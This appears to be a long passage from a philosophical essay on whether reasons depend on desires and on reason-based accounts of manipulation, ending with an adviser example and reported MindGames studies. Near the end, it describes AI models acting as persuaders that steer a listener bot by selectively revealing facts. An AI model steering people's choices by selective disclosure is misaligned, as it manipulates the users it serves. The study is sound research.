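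Schroeder rejects the idea behind this premise, that a desire can explain a reason only if there is a reason to have the desire. He calls this idea the "trickle-down theory". On his account, Ronnie's liking for dancing is only a background condition of his reason to go to the party, and it needs no reason of its own. Shemmer objects that Schroeder rejects the theory mainly because he dislikes its consequences. Shemmer would rather deny the first premise. On his view, if a desire gives reasons, it also gives a reason to keep that desire, provided it is fully informed and the person endorses it on reflection.

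Parfit thinks this is clearly false, because a wish for future pain would then be a reason to go on wishing for it. Shemmer answers that most people would never endorse such a wish, so their intuitions are a poor guide to the case of the rare person who did. The argument has then returned to what Shemmer calls a "trench war" of intuitions. Parfit also took Schroeder's concern about counterexamples as a sign that Schroeder didn't really accept his own theory. In *What Matters about Meta-Ethics?*, Schroeder calls the evidence for this paltry, since he had only admitted that the examples were intuitively forceful and tried to explain that force away.

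Alan Goldman's argument for internalism suggests another way to stop the chain. As Brunero explains it, a belief succeeds when it is true, and evidence gives reasons for belief because it indicates truth. Goldman thinks an action succeeds when it fulfils the desire that prompts it, so reasons for action indicate ways of fulfilling desires. The last desire in a chain would then need no further support, because it sets the standard of success. Brunero objects with the example of a morning when a household repair went wrong and he kicked his garage door. Assuming that he wanted to kick it, the kick was a complete success, and walking away would have been no more successful if he had wanted to do that. But he clearly had more reason to walk away. Goldman replies that rational people satisfy their deepest desires first. Brunero thinks Goldman has replaced one aim with another without saying so,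 since it is hard to believe that a man kicking a door is aiming to satisfy his desires as fully as possible. An externalist could also insist that the aim of action is to promote what is valuable.

The objection about chains seems to me weaker than the one about Tuesdays.

 It works only against people who already accept that whatever gives a reason must have a reason behind it, and Schroeder does not.

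### McDowell on upbringing

None of this answers Williams's challenge about Owen Wingrave, which was to explain how thinking correctly could bring someone to be moved by an external reason when nothing in their motivational set leads there. John McDowell took it up in *Might There Be External Reasons?* (1995). He accepts that a person who comes to believe in such a reason must gain the motive by coming to see the matter correctly, but denies that they have to get there by reasoning. Like Aristotle, he thinks people learn what counts as a reason through upbringing, which shapes what they notice and feel before they can follow an argument about it. If the husband's upbringing went badly, there may be no argument from what he now cares about that would bring him to see his wife's unhappiness as a reason. It might take something more like a conversion, after which he would see a reason that he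 had all along.

On this view an externalist doesn't have to accuse the husband of irrationality, so Williams's charge of bluff doesn't apply. The husband may reason well from what he can see. Williams replied that a person of good character wouldn't be in the husband's position, so what would move such a person may be a poor guide to what the husband, with his faults, has reason to do. Smith's example of the angry squash player shows that this can matter, since what a calm man would do isn't always the best thing for an angry man to try. McDowell's view also gives no neutral test of who sees correctly. Two people with different upbringings could each think the other had missed something, and neither could expect to settle it by argument.

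### How desires come back in

Externalists can accept that what people want affects what reasons they have. Parfit says that people have some reasons only because they have certain desires, although the desires don't provide those reasons. The reasons are provided by the effects of having the desires, since getting what one wants may be a pleasure and going without it may be distressing or distracting. Scanlon makes a similar point about choosing a career. Many ways to spend a life are worthwhile, but a person has good reason to choose only among those that appeal to them. Scanlon calls being drawn to philosophy a "subjective condition" of having a good reason to become a philosopher. The reason itself is that philosophy is a worthwhile way to spend a life and one that appeals to this person.

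An externalist can therefore explain why Ronnie and Bradley differ. Both have reason to do what they would enjoy, and only Ronnie would enjoy the dancing. Schroeder explains in the same way why Al and Andy, who have made different promises, should be in different places at noon. Parfit thinks that people who hate a sensation others like are making no mistake about value, so Bradley isn't missing anything. Schroeder doubted that any one shared reason could cover all such cases, but an externalist can use several. Enjoyment may explain Ronnie's reason to go to the party, while Brett's reason to work on his dissertation may depend on the worth of the research and the years he has put into it.

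Consent works in a similar way. Whether you have a reason not to ride off on your neighbour's bicycle depends on whether she has agreed to lend it, not on whether you care about her permission. Her consent also differs from her desire, since she might lend you the bicycle reluctantly, or refuse even though she would be glad to see it used.

Parfit has an example that helps to distinguish this view from the Humean theory, though a Humean may suspect that they are the same. A power-hungry businessman is basking in the sun. When asked why, he says he is enjoying himself. This is baffling, because he never does anything for enjoyment. His doctor has told him to relax or his health will suffer, and with it his pursuit of wealth and power. He doesn't want pleasure for its own sake. On a theory of present desires, the pleasure gives him a reason only because it helps him get back to work. An externalist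 can say that it is also a reason in its own right. The theories differ in the opposite way if Ronnie has injured his knee and still longs to dance, although he would hate every minute of it. On the simplest Humean theory, he has a reason to go. On Parfit's view, the longing itself gives him no reason, though he might have one if staying home would leave him moping all evening.

### What an externalist persuader has to know

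Suppose a friend wants to persuade the businessman to stay in the sun for another hour by giving him good reasons. The friend has to know what is worthwhile, including that enjoyment is worth having for its own sake and roughly how much it matters compared with an hour's work. The friend also has to know the relevant facts about the man: that he really is enjoying himself, that he hasn't promised to be somewhere else, and perhaps that he burns easily. Only some of these facts concern his attitudes.

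A Humean persuader also needs facts about the person, and can't quite do without a theory of value. Sobel points out that the claim that desires give reasons doesn't itself depend on anyone's desires. If it did, a person who didn't care about the claim could make it false in their own case. Anyone who sets out to offer good reasons has to rely on some view about what makes things reasons, though the externalist needs a much more detailed one than the Humean.

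In some ways, it is easier to know what is worthwhile than what a particular person wants. We can know that a stranger has a reason to avoid agony without studying the stranger's desires. That knowledge also applies to the next person, whereas desires vary, change and stay hidden. *Does Anything Matter?* describes Parfit as comparing our grasp of such truths to our grasp that 1 + 1 = 2. He admits that value-based theories differ a great deal. On some, it matters most that things go best for everyone, while on others people may give priority to themselves and those they love, or have reason to stay loyal to a dead friend. But he thinks that on all of them, people have a reason to avoid pain. Recognising reasons that don't depend on desires is also not unusual. As Brunero notes, reliable testimony that a film ends tragically is a reason to believe that it does, even for someone who would much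 rather not know.

The case for desire-based theories starts from the deep disagreement about right and wrong among thoughtful people, including great philosophers. Parfit hoped that they would mostly agree under ideal conditions, but that is as hard to check as Smith's claim about fully rational people. Claims about desires are also easier to check. If a friend wrongly assumes that Bradley likes dancing, Bradley can correct him and will usually be right. Nobody has that kind of authority about whether a dissertation is worth more than an album. Julia Markovits observes that beliefs can rest on sensory experience, and argues that no ends are uncontroversial enough, and hard enough to adopt by mistake, to support action in the same way. Avoiding agony looks like a good candidate, but it is difficult to think of many others.

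Street also objects that if evolution and culture explain our beliefs about value without appeal to facts about value, those beliefs would be true only by a striking coincidence. In the comments on the blog post *On Parfit on Knowing What Matters* (2018), its author replies that we can test some of our beliefs about value against the others, and that a demand to defend all of them at once is too sceptical. This is a fair answer to someone who doubts everything, but it is less helpful to a persuader whose listener holds opposing beliefs that are equally coherent. If McDowell is right, a persuader with a bad upbringing might also be unable to see some reasons and have no way to tell.

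Which answer is better depends on the claim about value. It is easier to know that agony is bad than to know almost anything about a stranger's desires, but people seldom need persuading that agony is bad. They need advice when good things conflict, and the externalist's task looks harder in those cases. A doctor discussing another round of chemotherapy can be certain that pain is bad and that more life is usually good, and still not know how many weeks of sickness an extra month is worth. Asking the patient would help even if Scanlon is right that desires rarely give reasons. The patient's attraction to an option may be evidence that it is worth choosing, and may be one of the conditions that make it worth choosing for that patient.

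## Accounts of manipulation that turn on good reasons

A doctor who frightens a patient into another round of chemotherapy may get the same decision as a doctor who explains the reasons for and against it. Several philosophers think the difference between these doctors is how they treat the patient's reasons, and they define manipulation by that difference. Any such definition needs a view on which reasons are good and who should judge them. Most leave at least one of these questions partly open.

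### Bad reasons disguised as good ones

Claudia Mills holds that a manipulator tries to change what someone believes or wants by offering bad reasons disguised as good ones, or faulty arguments disguised as sound ones. The manipulator, she adds, "knows these to be bad reasons and faulty arguments" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation). Taken strictly, this means that a reason the manipulator offers must be bad and that the manipulator must know it is. Suppose Caroline believes that the Alcove has stopped serving onion rings but tells Max that it still has them. If the restaurant put them back on the menu that morning, she has accidentally given him a good reason. On this strict reading, she has tried to manipulate him and failed.

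Robert Noggle (1996) holds that there are norms or ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions. A belief should be true, for instance, and an emotion should suit the situation. He defines manipulative action as the attempt, successful or not, to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of these ideals. The relevant ideals are the ones the influencer holds for that person. Klenk points out in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that this keeps a parallel with deception, which depends on what the deceiver takes to be true. It also means Noggle doesn't have to say which norms are correct.

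The 1996 definition runs into trouble because influencers can have bad ideals. A father might sincerely believe that his daughter ought to feel terrible about moving to another city, and work on her until she does. Most people would call this a guilt trip. But he is trying to make her feelings match his ideal for her, so by that definition he hasn't manipulated her.

Klenk gives a stranger example, in which Kelly wants Bart to vote for Joe Biden. In the example, there is plenty of evidence in Biden's favour, but Bart's views about whom to trust let him take in only the evidence for Donald Trump. So Kelly appeals to Bart's enthusiasm for donkeys, the symbol of Biden's party, and to his firm belief that anyone associated with donkeys belongs in office. Kelly thinks that people are justified in believing only what the evidence available to them supports. By that standard Bart's new belief is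 faulty, so on Noggle's definition Kelly has manipulated him. Klenk isn't sure that this is manipulation. It would be odd if Kelly could avoid manipulating Bart by adopting a different theory of justification and saying exactly the same things to him.

Jason Hanna's definition avoids both problems by making the standard objective. He suggests that manipulation, or at least some of it, is the intentional use of non-rational means of influence that make a person's deliberation worse. The father manipulates his daughter if the guilt he produces is excessive, whatever he thinks of it. But this definition allows manipulation by honest mistake. A health official who used frightening pictures, sincerely believing the danger was as great as they suggested, would be manipulating people if the science was wrong. Anne Barnhill suggests that ordinary usage is inconsistent about whether the manipulator's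 standard or an objective one matters.

An objective standard still needs a view of what reasons depend on. The father and daughter might agree about every fact and still disagree about whether family loyalty gives her a reason to stay if she feels none. Williams and Owen Wingrave's family disagree in the same way. If she has such a reason, some guilt about leaving may be appropriate; otherwise, any guilt may be excessive.

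### Serving our ends or finding the reasons there are

Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, disputes the view that manipulation always bypasses or subverts a person's rational capacities. By these he means the capacities to revise beliefs logically, to judge options by one's own beliefs, values and preferences, to adjust those in the light of new information, and to act on the result. Manipulation often doesn't bypass them. For example, a sceptical politician who quotes Scripture to religious voters relies on them to draw conclusions from it. Subverting these capacities might mean stopping them from fulfilling their function, which can be understood narrowly or widely. On the narrow reading, their function is to help people achieve their ends, given their present beliefs and values. On the wide reading, it is to guide people towards what is supported by "whatever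 reasons there are", whether or not those reasons figure in their present beliefs or preferences.

The narrow reading seems to explain Gorin's case Futile Treatment. Dr Rasmussin has a ninety-year-old patient, Ms Jackson, who probably has no more than six months to live. One of her ailments is curable but not life-threatening. The treatment is expensive and scarce, and Rasmussin thinks it should go to someone younger or healthier who would live to enjoy the benefit. Ms Jackson insists on having it because she believes that no treatment is futile if it might improve her health or extend her life. Rasmussin does not intend to provide it, but he doesn't want to hurt her by explaining why. He instead tells her, truthfully, that 10 per cent of patients do not survive the treatment, choosing the statistic for its effect as the surgeon chose his wording. She decides that the treatment is too risky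 and "refuses" it.

In the example, she would have kept demanding the treatment if she had heard the survival rate. Gorin argues that her own values made it rational for her to insist, so the doctor's choice of words stopped her rational capacities from serving her ends. But a one-in-ten chance of dying is a large risk to take to cure an ailment that wasn't going to kill her, and somebody who cared more about living longer than about feeling better might sensibly refuse. Gorin therefore has to assume that her ends favour the treatment. To apply the narrow reading to an actual patient, we would have to find out how much she cared about living longer and how much about feeling better.

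On the wide reading, it also matters whether Rasmussin is right about the scarce treatment. If the needs of other patients give Ms Jackson most reason to go without it, then he has steered her towards what she has most reason to do. He hasn't subverted her rational capacities if their function is only to produce the right conduct. But she refused because a number frightened her, not for the sake of another patient. If the function of those capacities is also to get her to act for the reasons there are, he has subverted them.

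In Lucrative Suicide, James stands to inherit money from his cousin Jacques. After long reflection, Jacques has become convinced that without God, life would have no meaning and he would have no reason to go on living. But he believes in God, so he is motivated to live. James finds the most powerful arguments against God's existence and presents them to Jacques, intending him to accept them and kill himself. Jacques thinks the arguments over, accepts them and takes his own life.

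Gorin regards this as manipulation that the narrow reading misses. James doesn't cause panic or exploit a bias, he leaves Jacques free to reflect calmly, and Jacques reasons correctly from what he already believes and values. On the wide reading, we can say that Jacques was wrong to think that a life without God is meaningless, or that death is the right response to a meaningless life. James has then supplied a motivating reason but arguably not a normative one. Mills's account doesn't quite fit, because James never presents God's non-existence as a good reason for suicide, but relies on Jacques already thinking that it is. Gorin therefore amends the account so that a manipulator either knowingly passes off bad reasons as good or exploits someone's existing mistake about which reasons are good.

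The narrow and wide readings resemble desire-based and desire-independent theories of reasons, but they don't match them exactly. The narrow reading takes Jacques's attitudes as they stand, mistakes included. Few Humeans would do that when deciding what he has reason to do, since even the simplest Humean theory bases reasons on what would actually serve a person's desires. Williams could go further and say that Jacques had no reason to die, and that James exploited a mistake, if Jacques would have stopped wanting to die once he had vividly imagined the years ahead of him. But if Jacques would still have wanted to die after the soundest deliberation, a Humean would have to accept that he had some reason to do what he did. An externalist could still say that his life was worth living whatever he wanted, and that James exploited his failure to see it.

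A Humean can therefore accept the wide reading too, because Humeans and externalists agree that there are reasons but disagree about what explains them. The wide reading does not settle that dispute, so in the hardest version of the case, whether James led Jacques away from his reasons depends on which theory is true.

### Falling short

Massimo Renzo's definition explicitly covers cases where people do the right thing for the wrong reason. In the 2025 formulation that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry quotes, manipulation involves intentionally interfering with people's efforts to respond adequately to their reasons for action, so that they either fail to do what they have reason to do or do it for the wrong reason. Ms Jackson's case would be of the second kind if the doctor was right about the treatment.

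Renzo's *Manipulation and liability to defensive harm* (2021) illustrates the two kinds of failure with a policy against discrimination at work. Someone might play on your insecurity to get you to oppose the policy. Or they might persuade you to support it, but only as a way to impress your boss.

The second example depends heavily on the theory of reasons. An externalist can hold that the policy's fairness ought to move you and that your boss's good opinion is a poor substitute. But suppose you want a promotion, care nothing about fairness, and wouldn't come to care about it however long you thought. On a Humean theory, the promotion may then be your only reason to support the policy. If so, your colleague has pointed out a real reason, and it's hard to see how you have fallen short by acting on it. A Humean and an externalist who both accepted Renzo's definition could therefore disagree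 about whether your colleague's remark was manipulation or ordinary advice.

We can't tell whether someone has been manipulated just by examining how they reasoned. In another of Renzo's examples, Al gives Bianca overwhelming evidence that Clint is about to detonate a bomb that will kill many innocent people. In one version, Al dislikes Clint and knows there is no bomb. In the other, he reasonably and sincerely believes there is one. Bianca can't tell the two situations apart, yet Al manipulates her only in the first. On Renzo's definition, this is because Al intends her to go wrong only in the first version, and he can intend that only if he has some idea of what she has reason to do.

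In his 2025 book *Manipulation*, Noggle defines manipulation as influence that operates by inducing a mistake. These mistakes include the faulty mental states of his earlier account and akratic choices, in which people act against their own judgement of what is best. A tired parent who buys a teenager a new phone to stop the nagging, while still thinking it a bad idea, makes the second kind of mistake. The purchase is a mistake by the parent's own standard, whether or not phones are good for teenagers. A false belief is a mistake whatever the believer's standards, so "mistake" seems to cover different sorts of failure. The definition also leaves open whether following a desire for something worthless is a mistake, and Humeans and externalists would probably disagree about that.

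### When every reason is a good one

Gorin observes that if manipulators treat reasons only as what Mills calls "causal levers", they will use good reasons whenever those work better than bad ones. In his example Trust Me, a speaker plans to tell someone an outrageous lie in two months' time, and spends those months trying to win the person's trust by giving sensible advice, making sound arguments and criticising people who lie. The speaker then has to leave the country and never tells the lie. Gorin thinks the listener has still been manipulated.

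Gorin's other example is a presidential candidate, Green, who cares only about global warming. She adopts the popular position on every other issue, argues for it persuasively, wins, and then pursues climate policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin adds that the popular policies might even be objectively correct, in which case people who voted for her platform were following good reasons.

I don't find these cases decisive. The speaker in Trust Me hides an intention to lie, and anyone deciding whether to trust the speaker would want to know about it. Green's voters don't know what she mainly plans to do in office. A defender of the reason-based standard could say that both speakers offer good reasons for some things while concealing a good reason against something else. Lucrative Suicide raises a similar difficulty. If God does not exist and James's arguments are sound, James has given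 Jacques excellent reasons for a belief. But James wants an action, and the belief leads to it only through a further assumption that James may think is false. The defender can insist that a persuader must have good reasons for the action as well.

This reply doesn't help with Anna and Bob, who appear in Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*. They are discussing the ethics of abortion. Anna is strongly pro-choice, and she knows some facts about fetal development that Bob would probably take as a reason to be wary of her position. She thinks he would be wrong to do so. The facts are true, but in her view they would mislead him, so she deliberately avoids mentioning them. Everything she does say is accurate and relevant, and she sincerely believes her conclusion. Breakey calls this "rational manipulation" and defines it by five conditions:

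1. The speaker aims to persuade the listener of a claim.
2. The speaker believes that the claim is true and rationally justifiable.
3. The speaker knows of some correct information or argument that the listener might take as important evidence against the claim.
4. The speaker deliberately leaves it out, for fear that it would mislead the listener.
5. The listener has no compelling reason to expect the speaker to do this.

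On most of the accounts so far, Anna isn't manipulating Bob. She isn't presenting reasons she knows to be bad as good ones, and she is trying to make Bob's beliefs meet her ideals for them. She doesn't want him to respond badly to the reasons there are, because she thinks the facts she left out are no reason to reject her view. Even if she is right, Bob seems entitled to complain. Breakey explains the complaint in terms of autonomy. Bob agreed to a discussion, and he had no reason to suspect that Anna was choosing his evidence for him. She also thought he reasoned poorly, so she substituted her own reasoning for his without telling him. If he later comes across the facts, he won't know how to answer them, and he may stop trusting her.

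One objection is that nobody can mention everything. Breakey allows a speaker with limited time to concentrate on what seem the most important points, but thinks this doesn't excuse omissions in a long or repeated discussion. He also allows a speaker to leave things out where people expect one-sided argument, such as in a sales pitch, or when the speaker knows the listener already has the evidence. He doesn't accept the excuse that Bob could do his own research, since Bob doesn't know that anything is missing. Some settings remain unclear. For example, a patient may expect a doctor to raise anything the patient would find relevant, while the doctor thinks the job is to explain the science.

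Someone might call Anna's fault a lack of candour and keep the word "manipulation" for something else. Even so, honest persuasion requires more than good reasons sincerely offered for a conclusion the speaker believes. Unlike the earlier accounts, Breakey's conditions depend on what the listener, here Bob, would treat as relevant, even if he would be wrong to do so. Anna can deliberately hide what Bob would treat as relevant only because she has a fairly good idea of what it is.

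### Not caring whether people see reasons

Klenk's own account drops the requirement that manipulators aim to lead people astray. He thinks they share a kind of negligence, in that they choose a method because it works, without caring whether it reveals reasons to the other person. His test is whether the influencer would have chosen a different method if this one had not revealed reasons. An honest persuader would have, but James presumably would not, since he chose arguments only because they were likely to get him the money. A school cafeteria manager who puts healthy food where pupils are most likely to take it may care a good deal about their health, but Klenk counts this as manipulation too if the manager doesn't mind whether they see any reason to eat it.

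This verdict is less harsh than it sounds, because Klenk doesn't think manipulation is always wrong. He accepts that parents often manipulate small children and that lovers may manipulate each other legitimately. His account also requires less goodwill than one might expect. Someone who puts up a poster describing the real benefits of a new medicine needn't care about the aims of everyone who walks past. Honest persuaders have to care how they change people's minds, but they can want the change for their own benefit.

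Klenk calls revealing reasons an "internalist notion", meaning that a method reveals reasons only if it helps people do what reasons support because they recognise those reasons. Arguments can do this, but so can pictures and displays of emotion. This notion is distinct from internalism about reasons, so an externalist can accept it. On McDowell's view, for example, a cruel husband may have a reason to be kind that his upbringing prevents him from seeing. A speech about kindness might state that reason without revealing it to him. If the speaker knew this and gave the speech anyway, because it would shame him into behaving, then on Klenk's test the speaker would be manipulating him with a good reason.

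The details of the account are less convincing. Klenk imagines someone whom we could influence only through written proofs, which always reveal reasons. Nobody could fail the test with such a person, yet he thinks manipulation should still be possible. So he adds that people also manipulate if the method they choose would not reveal reasons. But the proofs do reveal reasons, so the addition doesn't solve the problem. The account looks better without this addition, which also seems to count Caroline as manipulating Max when she honestly tells him about onion rings that the Alcove no longer serves, at least if only real facts can be reasons.

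Anna is a difficult case for the original test as well. If her method consists of the arguments she gives Bob, she passes, because she wouldn't have used arguments she thought were bad. If it also includes what she leaves out, the answer is less clear, though she could say she was sparing him a distraction. Klenk admits that it is an open question how to tell methods of influence apart.

### Gibert's objection

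Sophie Gibert denies that damage to people's reasoning explains why manipulation is wrong. Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, sets out her argument and replies to it. Gibert describes a saleswoman who shows a customer the expensive suits first, so that he will be willing to pay more for a sweater and tie afterwards. A lawyer chooses an expert witness partly because he is a charismatic family man. A basketball player taunts an opponent for playing it safe, hoping to provoke him into foolish risks. In each case, one person makes another's reasoning worse, but Gibert thinks nobody is wronged. On her "Reductive View", manipulation is wrong only when, and because, it infringes some other right that the manipulated person has against interference.

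If she is correct, we would need to know what people's rights are to decide whether influence is wrong, but not whether their reasons depend on their desires. Shlomo Cohen reaches a related conclusion with a different argument. In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, he argues that no feature that would make manipulation wrong, such as deception or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case of it.

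Parmer replies first that many people do object to such tactics. Courts limit what lawyers may present to a jury, and sports have penalties for unsporting conduct. Even if the tactics are permissible, manipulation could still be wrong by default, meaning wrong unless something special justifies it. Knocking people unconscious is wrong by default, but boxers may do it to each other because of the conventions of boxing. By taking part, negotiators and basketball players may likewise give up a claim not to be manipulated.

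Gibert answers that if negotiators had given up that claim, any manipulation of them should be acceptable, but it would still be wrong to bring up a man's shameful past so that he is too embarrassed to bargain well. Parmer points out that this also violates the man's privacy, and he hasn't given up his claim to that.

The reply works well for basketball but less well for the shop, since a customer looking for a sweater hasn't obviously agreed to a contest. But it's also less obvious that the saleswoman does nothing wrong, and a customer who discovered the trick might well feel cheated. One of Gibert's own examples raises a further difficulty for her. Molly and her friend Sue are both interested in Tom, who is not tall. Molly truthfully tells him that Sue has only dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested. Gibert says this violates his right not to be misled.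 Parmer objects that Gibert has no general theory of such rights, and that it would be hard to find one that forbids misleading people but permits manipulating them.

I think Parmer is right to press this point, because it is hard to say what is wrong with misleading Tom without mentioning that it spoils his attempt to work out what he has reason to do. But Gibert's examples show that spoiling someone's reasoning isn't always a serious wrong, and that people's expectations matter, as they did for Anna and Bob.

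### What each account asks of the influencer

The accounts also differ on what a person must do to avoid manipulating someone. Under the 1996 definition, it is enough to aim only at producing beliefs and feelings that the person sincerely thinks are right for the other. Under Hanna's account, a person who uses non-rational means may also need to be correct about the effect of those means.

| Account | What sets the standard | What the influencer must know, believe or care about to count as manipulating |
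|---|---|---|
| Mills | Which reasons are in fact good | Knows that the reasons or arguments offered are bad |
| Noggle (1996) | The influencer's ideals for the other person | Believes that the intended belief, desire or emotion falls short of those ideals |
| Hanna | Objective standards of deliberation | Intends to use non-rational means, but need not believe that they make deliberation worse |
| Renzo | The other person's reasons for action | Intends the person to fall short in responding to those reasons |
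| Noggle (2025) | Norms for mental states, and the person's own judgement in akratic choices | Not settled by the bare definition, which requires only that the influence work by inducing a mistake |
| Breakey, on rational manipulation | What the listener would take to be relevant | Believes the claim, knows of true information the listener might count against it, and fears that mentioning it would mislead |
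| Klenk | Reasons that the person can come to recognise | Does not care whether the method reveals reasons, so long as it works |

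## Whether a persuader must know the other person's desires

On Mills's account of manipulation, and on Noggle's early one, nobody manipulates a listener by offering a bad reason in the honest belief that it is a good one. A sincere speaker could satisfy both accounts while knowing almost nothing about the listener. But people who want to persuade honestly usually want their reasons to be good as well as sincere, and to be good regularly, not by luck. The following argument seems to show that they can manage this only if they know what the listener desires:

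1. Legitimate influence offers people good reasons.
2. What is a good reason for someone depends on that person's desires.
3. To meet a standard reliably, one must be able to tell when it is met.
4. Therefore a persuader who wants to influence people legitimately, and to do so reliably, must have a model of their desires.

Premise 1 comes from the reason-based accounts of manipulation. Gorin's cases of people who manipulate with good reasons don't refute it, because the premise is only that good reasons are necessary for legitimate influence, not that they are sufficient. Honest mistakes are a harder problem for the premise. When Caroline recommends the Alcove for onion rings that it no longer serves, she offers no objective reason, yet her influence on Max seems legitimate. Sincerity may be all that we can ask of her in one conversation. We ask more of a doctor or a financial adviser, whose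 sincerity would hardly excuse years of unsuitable advice. The argument is most plausible when applied to people in roles like these.

### Depending on desires and varying with them

Premise 2 can mean that some desire helps to explain every reason, which is what Humeans hold, or that reasons vary with desires. The conclusion requires the second reading, on which a persuader who is wrong about the listener's desires will tend to be wrong about the listener's reasons. Humeans disagree about how far reasons vary with desires. Schroeder calls some of them "revisionist", because they accept that people without suitable desires lack moral reasons. Philippa Foot, for example, once held that moral claims give reasons only to people who care about morality. "Conservative" Humeans think that everyone has a reason to help Katie, and are only offering a theory of where that reason comes from. On Foot's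 early view, someone who urges a passer-by to help Katie on moral grounds can't be sure of offering a reason without finding out whether the passer-by cares about morality, whereas on the conservative view they don't need to find this out.

Externalists can treat Ronnie's love of dancing as one of his circumstances, like a promise he has made, but they still need to know about it before recommending the party.

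Whichever theory is true, many everyday reasons vary with what people want, and a few may not. The theories' implications differ more when someone has to weigh conflicting reasons.

### Leaving the weighing to the listener

A procedure can be reliable even if the people who follow it can't tell whether it has worked in a particular case. This is a reason to doubt premise 3, even though it sounds like common sense. For example, Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, point out that film classification warnings describe what is in a film and not what effect it will have on a viewer. The classifiers don't know which viewers can't bear the sight of blood, but those viewers read the warning and stay away. Caroline's description of the menu can work the same way for Max.

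Even a persuader who only states facts has to choose which ones to state. Film warnings mention violence but usually not unhappy endings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation gives the example of nutrition labels, which might subtly lead people to choose food for its effect on their health rather than for its taste, although everything on the label is true. Stating every fact is seldom possible, and a patient who received every published study of a drug would probably be worse informed than one who received a good one-page summary. Whoever writes the summary needs some idea of what might matter to the patient, but it isn't obvious how much the writer needs to know.

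### Ann and Ben

Suppose an adviser has to summarise a plan for a manager, who will approve or reject it. The plan would save money in two ways, worth +5 and +4 on a common scale, and it carries a safety risk worth −3. The summary has room for only two of these three facts. One manager, Ann, gives cost a weight of 0.2 and safety a weight of 0.8, and another, Ben, has the reverse weights. If Ann knew all three facts, the plan would score 0.2 × (5 + 4) − 0.8 × 3 = −0.6, so by her own weights she should reject it. If Ben knew them, it would score +6.6 by his weights, so he should approve it.

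| Facts in the summary | Ann's total | Ben's total |
|---|---|---|
| All three | −0.6 | +6.6 |
| The two largest (both savings) | +1.8 | +7.2 |
| The largest for each concern (the bigger saving and the risk) | −1.4 | +3.4 |

Showing only the two largest facts leads Ann to approve a plan that she would reject if she knew everything, even though the rule sounds impartial and an adviser could adopt it without wanting the plan approved. If the adviser instead shows the largest fact for each concern, both managers decide as they would have with all the facts. To do this, the adviser needs to know only that cost and safety might each matter to a manager, not how much weight either manager gives them.

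This works for Ann and Ben but not for everyone. Let *w* be the weight a manager gives to cost and 1 − *w* the weight given to safety. On all the facts, the total is 9*w* − 3(1 − *w*), or 12*w* − 3, so the manager should approve if *w* is more than 0.25. On the balanced pair, the total is 8*w* − 3, so the manager will approve only if *w* is more than 0.375. Carla, a third manager, has a cost weight of 0.3. She should approve, because her total on all the facts is +0.6, but she will reject, because her total on the balanced pair is −0.6. If managers' weights were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the balanced pair would mislead one manager in eight, and the two savings alone would mislead one in four.

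The adviser can improve on this without learning anything about weights, for example by reporting the savings as a single figure of +9. This leaves room for the risk and gives every manager the full total. But if the saving of 4 comes from dismissing the night cleaners, the combined figure hides a fact that some managers would care about. The adviser then needs a longer list of things that managers might care about.

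An adviser who does this can still be persuading people and not just informing them. Persuasion aims at a particular conclusion, but that conclusion can be conditional. The adviser could write, "Approve this plan if cost matters to you more than a third as much as safety does." On this advice, Ann should reject the plan and Ben and Carla should approve it. The adviser could send the same sentence to managers they had never met. To follow it, though, managers must know their own weights, and real people may not.

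All this assumes that the correct weights are the ones a person happens to have. A Humean can defend this assumption with proportionalism, roughly the view that a stronger desire gives a weightier reason. *Why I'm still a proportionalist* (2016) argues that Humeans ought to accept this view. Schroeder rejects it, so even a Humean might doubt that Ann's 0.8 settles how much the risk should count.

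Now suppose that cost and safety deserve equal weight, whatever anyone wants. The total is then 0.5 × 9 − 0.5 × 3 = +3, so Ann's reasons support approval. She makes the right decision if she reads the summary that listed only the savings, but the wrong one if she has all the facts. An externalist still doesn't have to recommend that summary, because Ann would be approving the plan without having considered a real reason against it. She could also complain, as Bob could in Breakey's example, that somebody had chosen her evidence for her. It would be more honest to tell her about the risk and then argue that she is giving it too much weight. The adviser could make that argument to everyone, without knowing who needed to hear it, but would have to be right about the weights.

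### Asking

The adviser could also ask Ann what matters to her, but this is usually a way of getting a model of her desires. Asking what she would like to know can avoid the need for a model by leaving the choice of facts to her. Ann can then ask about safety without explaining why, but she can't ask about a risk she has no reason to suspect. Her answers may also be a poor guide, and Ashton and Franklin note that even the wording of a question can affect them. Writing about recommender systems, the software that picks films or posts for each user, they suggest that such a system could show users what it has inferred about their tastes, so that someone wrongly listed as a fan of 1970s musicals can correct it.

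Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, tested how well people and AI models do this kind of asking. In their game, MindGames, a persuader tries to get a listener to choose one of three proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of AI models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The listener likes, dislikes or is indifferent to each of these effects, and at first knows only five of the nine. They arranged the game so that revealing two particular facts would lead the listener to choose the persuader's proposal, while revealing all the facts would lead it to choose something else. The listener was a bot that chose strictly by its values and information, and revealed them only when asked. Human persuaders won 29 per cent of games when they had to find out what the bot knew and valued, and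 22 per cent when the screen told them.

In a follow-up, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, gave the same task to o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025. It won 65 per cent of games when the screen displayed the bot's values and knowledge, but only 6 per cent when it had to ask. It revealed about five facts a game, twice as many as the human persuaders did, which may be why it lost, since a bot that learns too much chooses a different proposal. (Newer models may well be better at asking.)

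To win the game, a persuader has to get the bot to make a choice that it wouldn't make if it had all the facts. Knowing the bot's values helps the persuader select facts for the persuader's own benefit. A persuader who wanted the bot to choose well could have told it everything without asking any questions. The game therefore doesn't show that every persuader needs to know the listener's desires. An honest adviser needs to know them only when there isn't room for all the facts.

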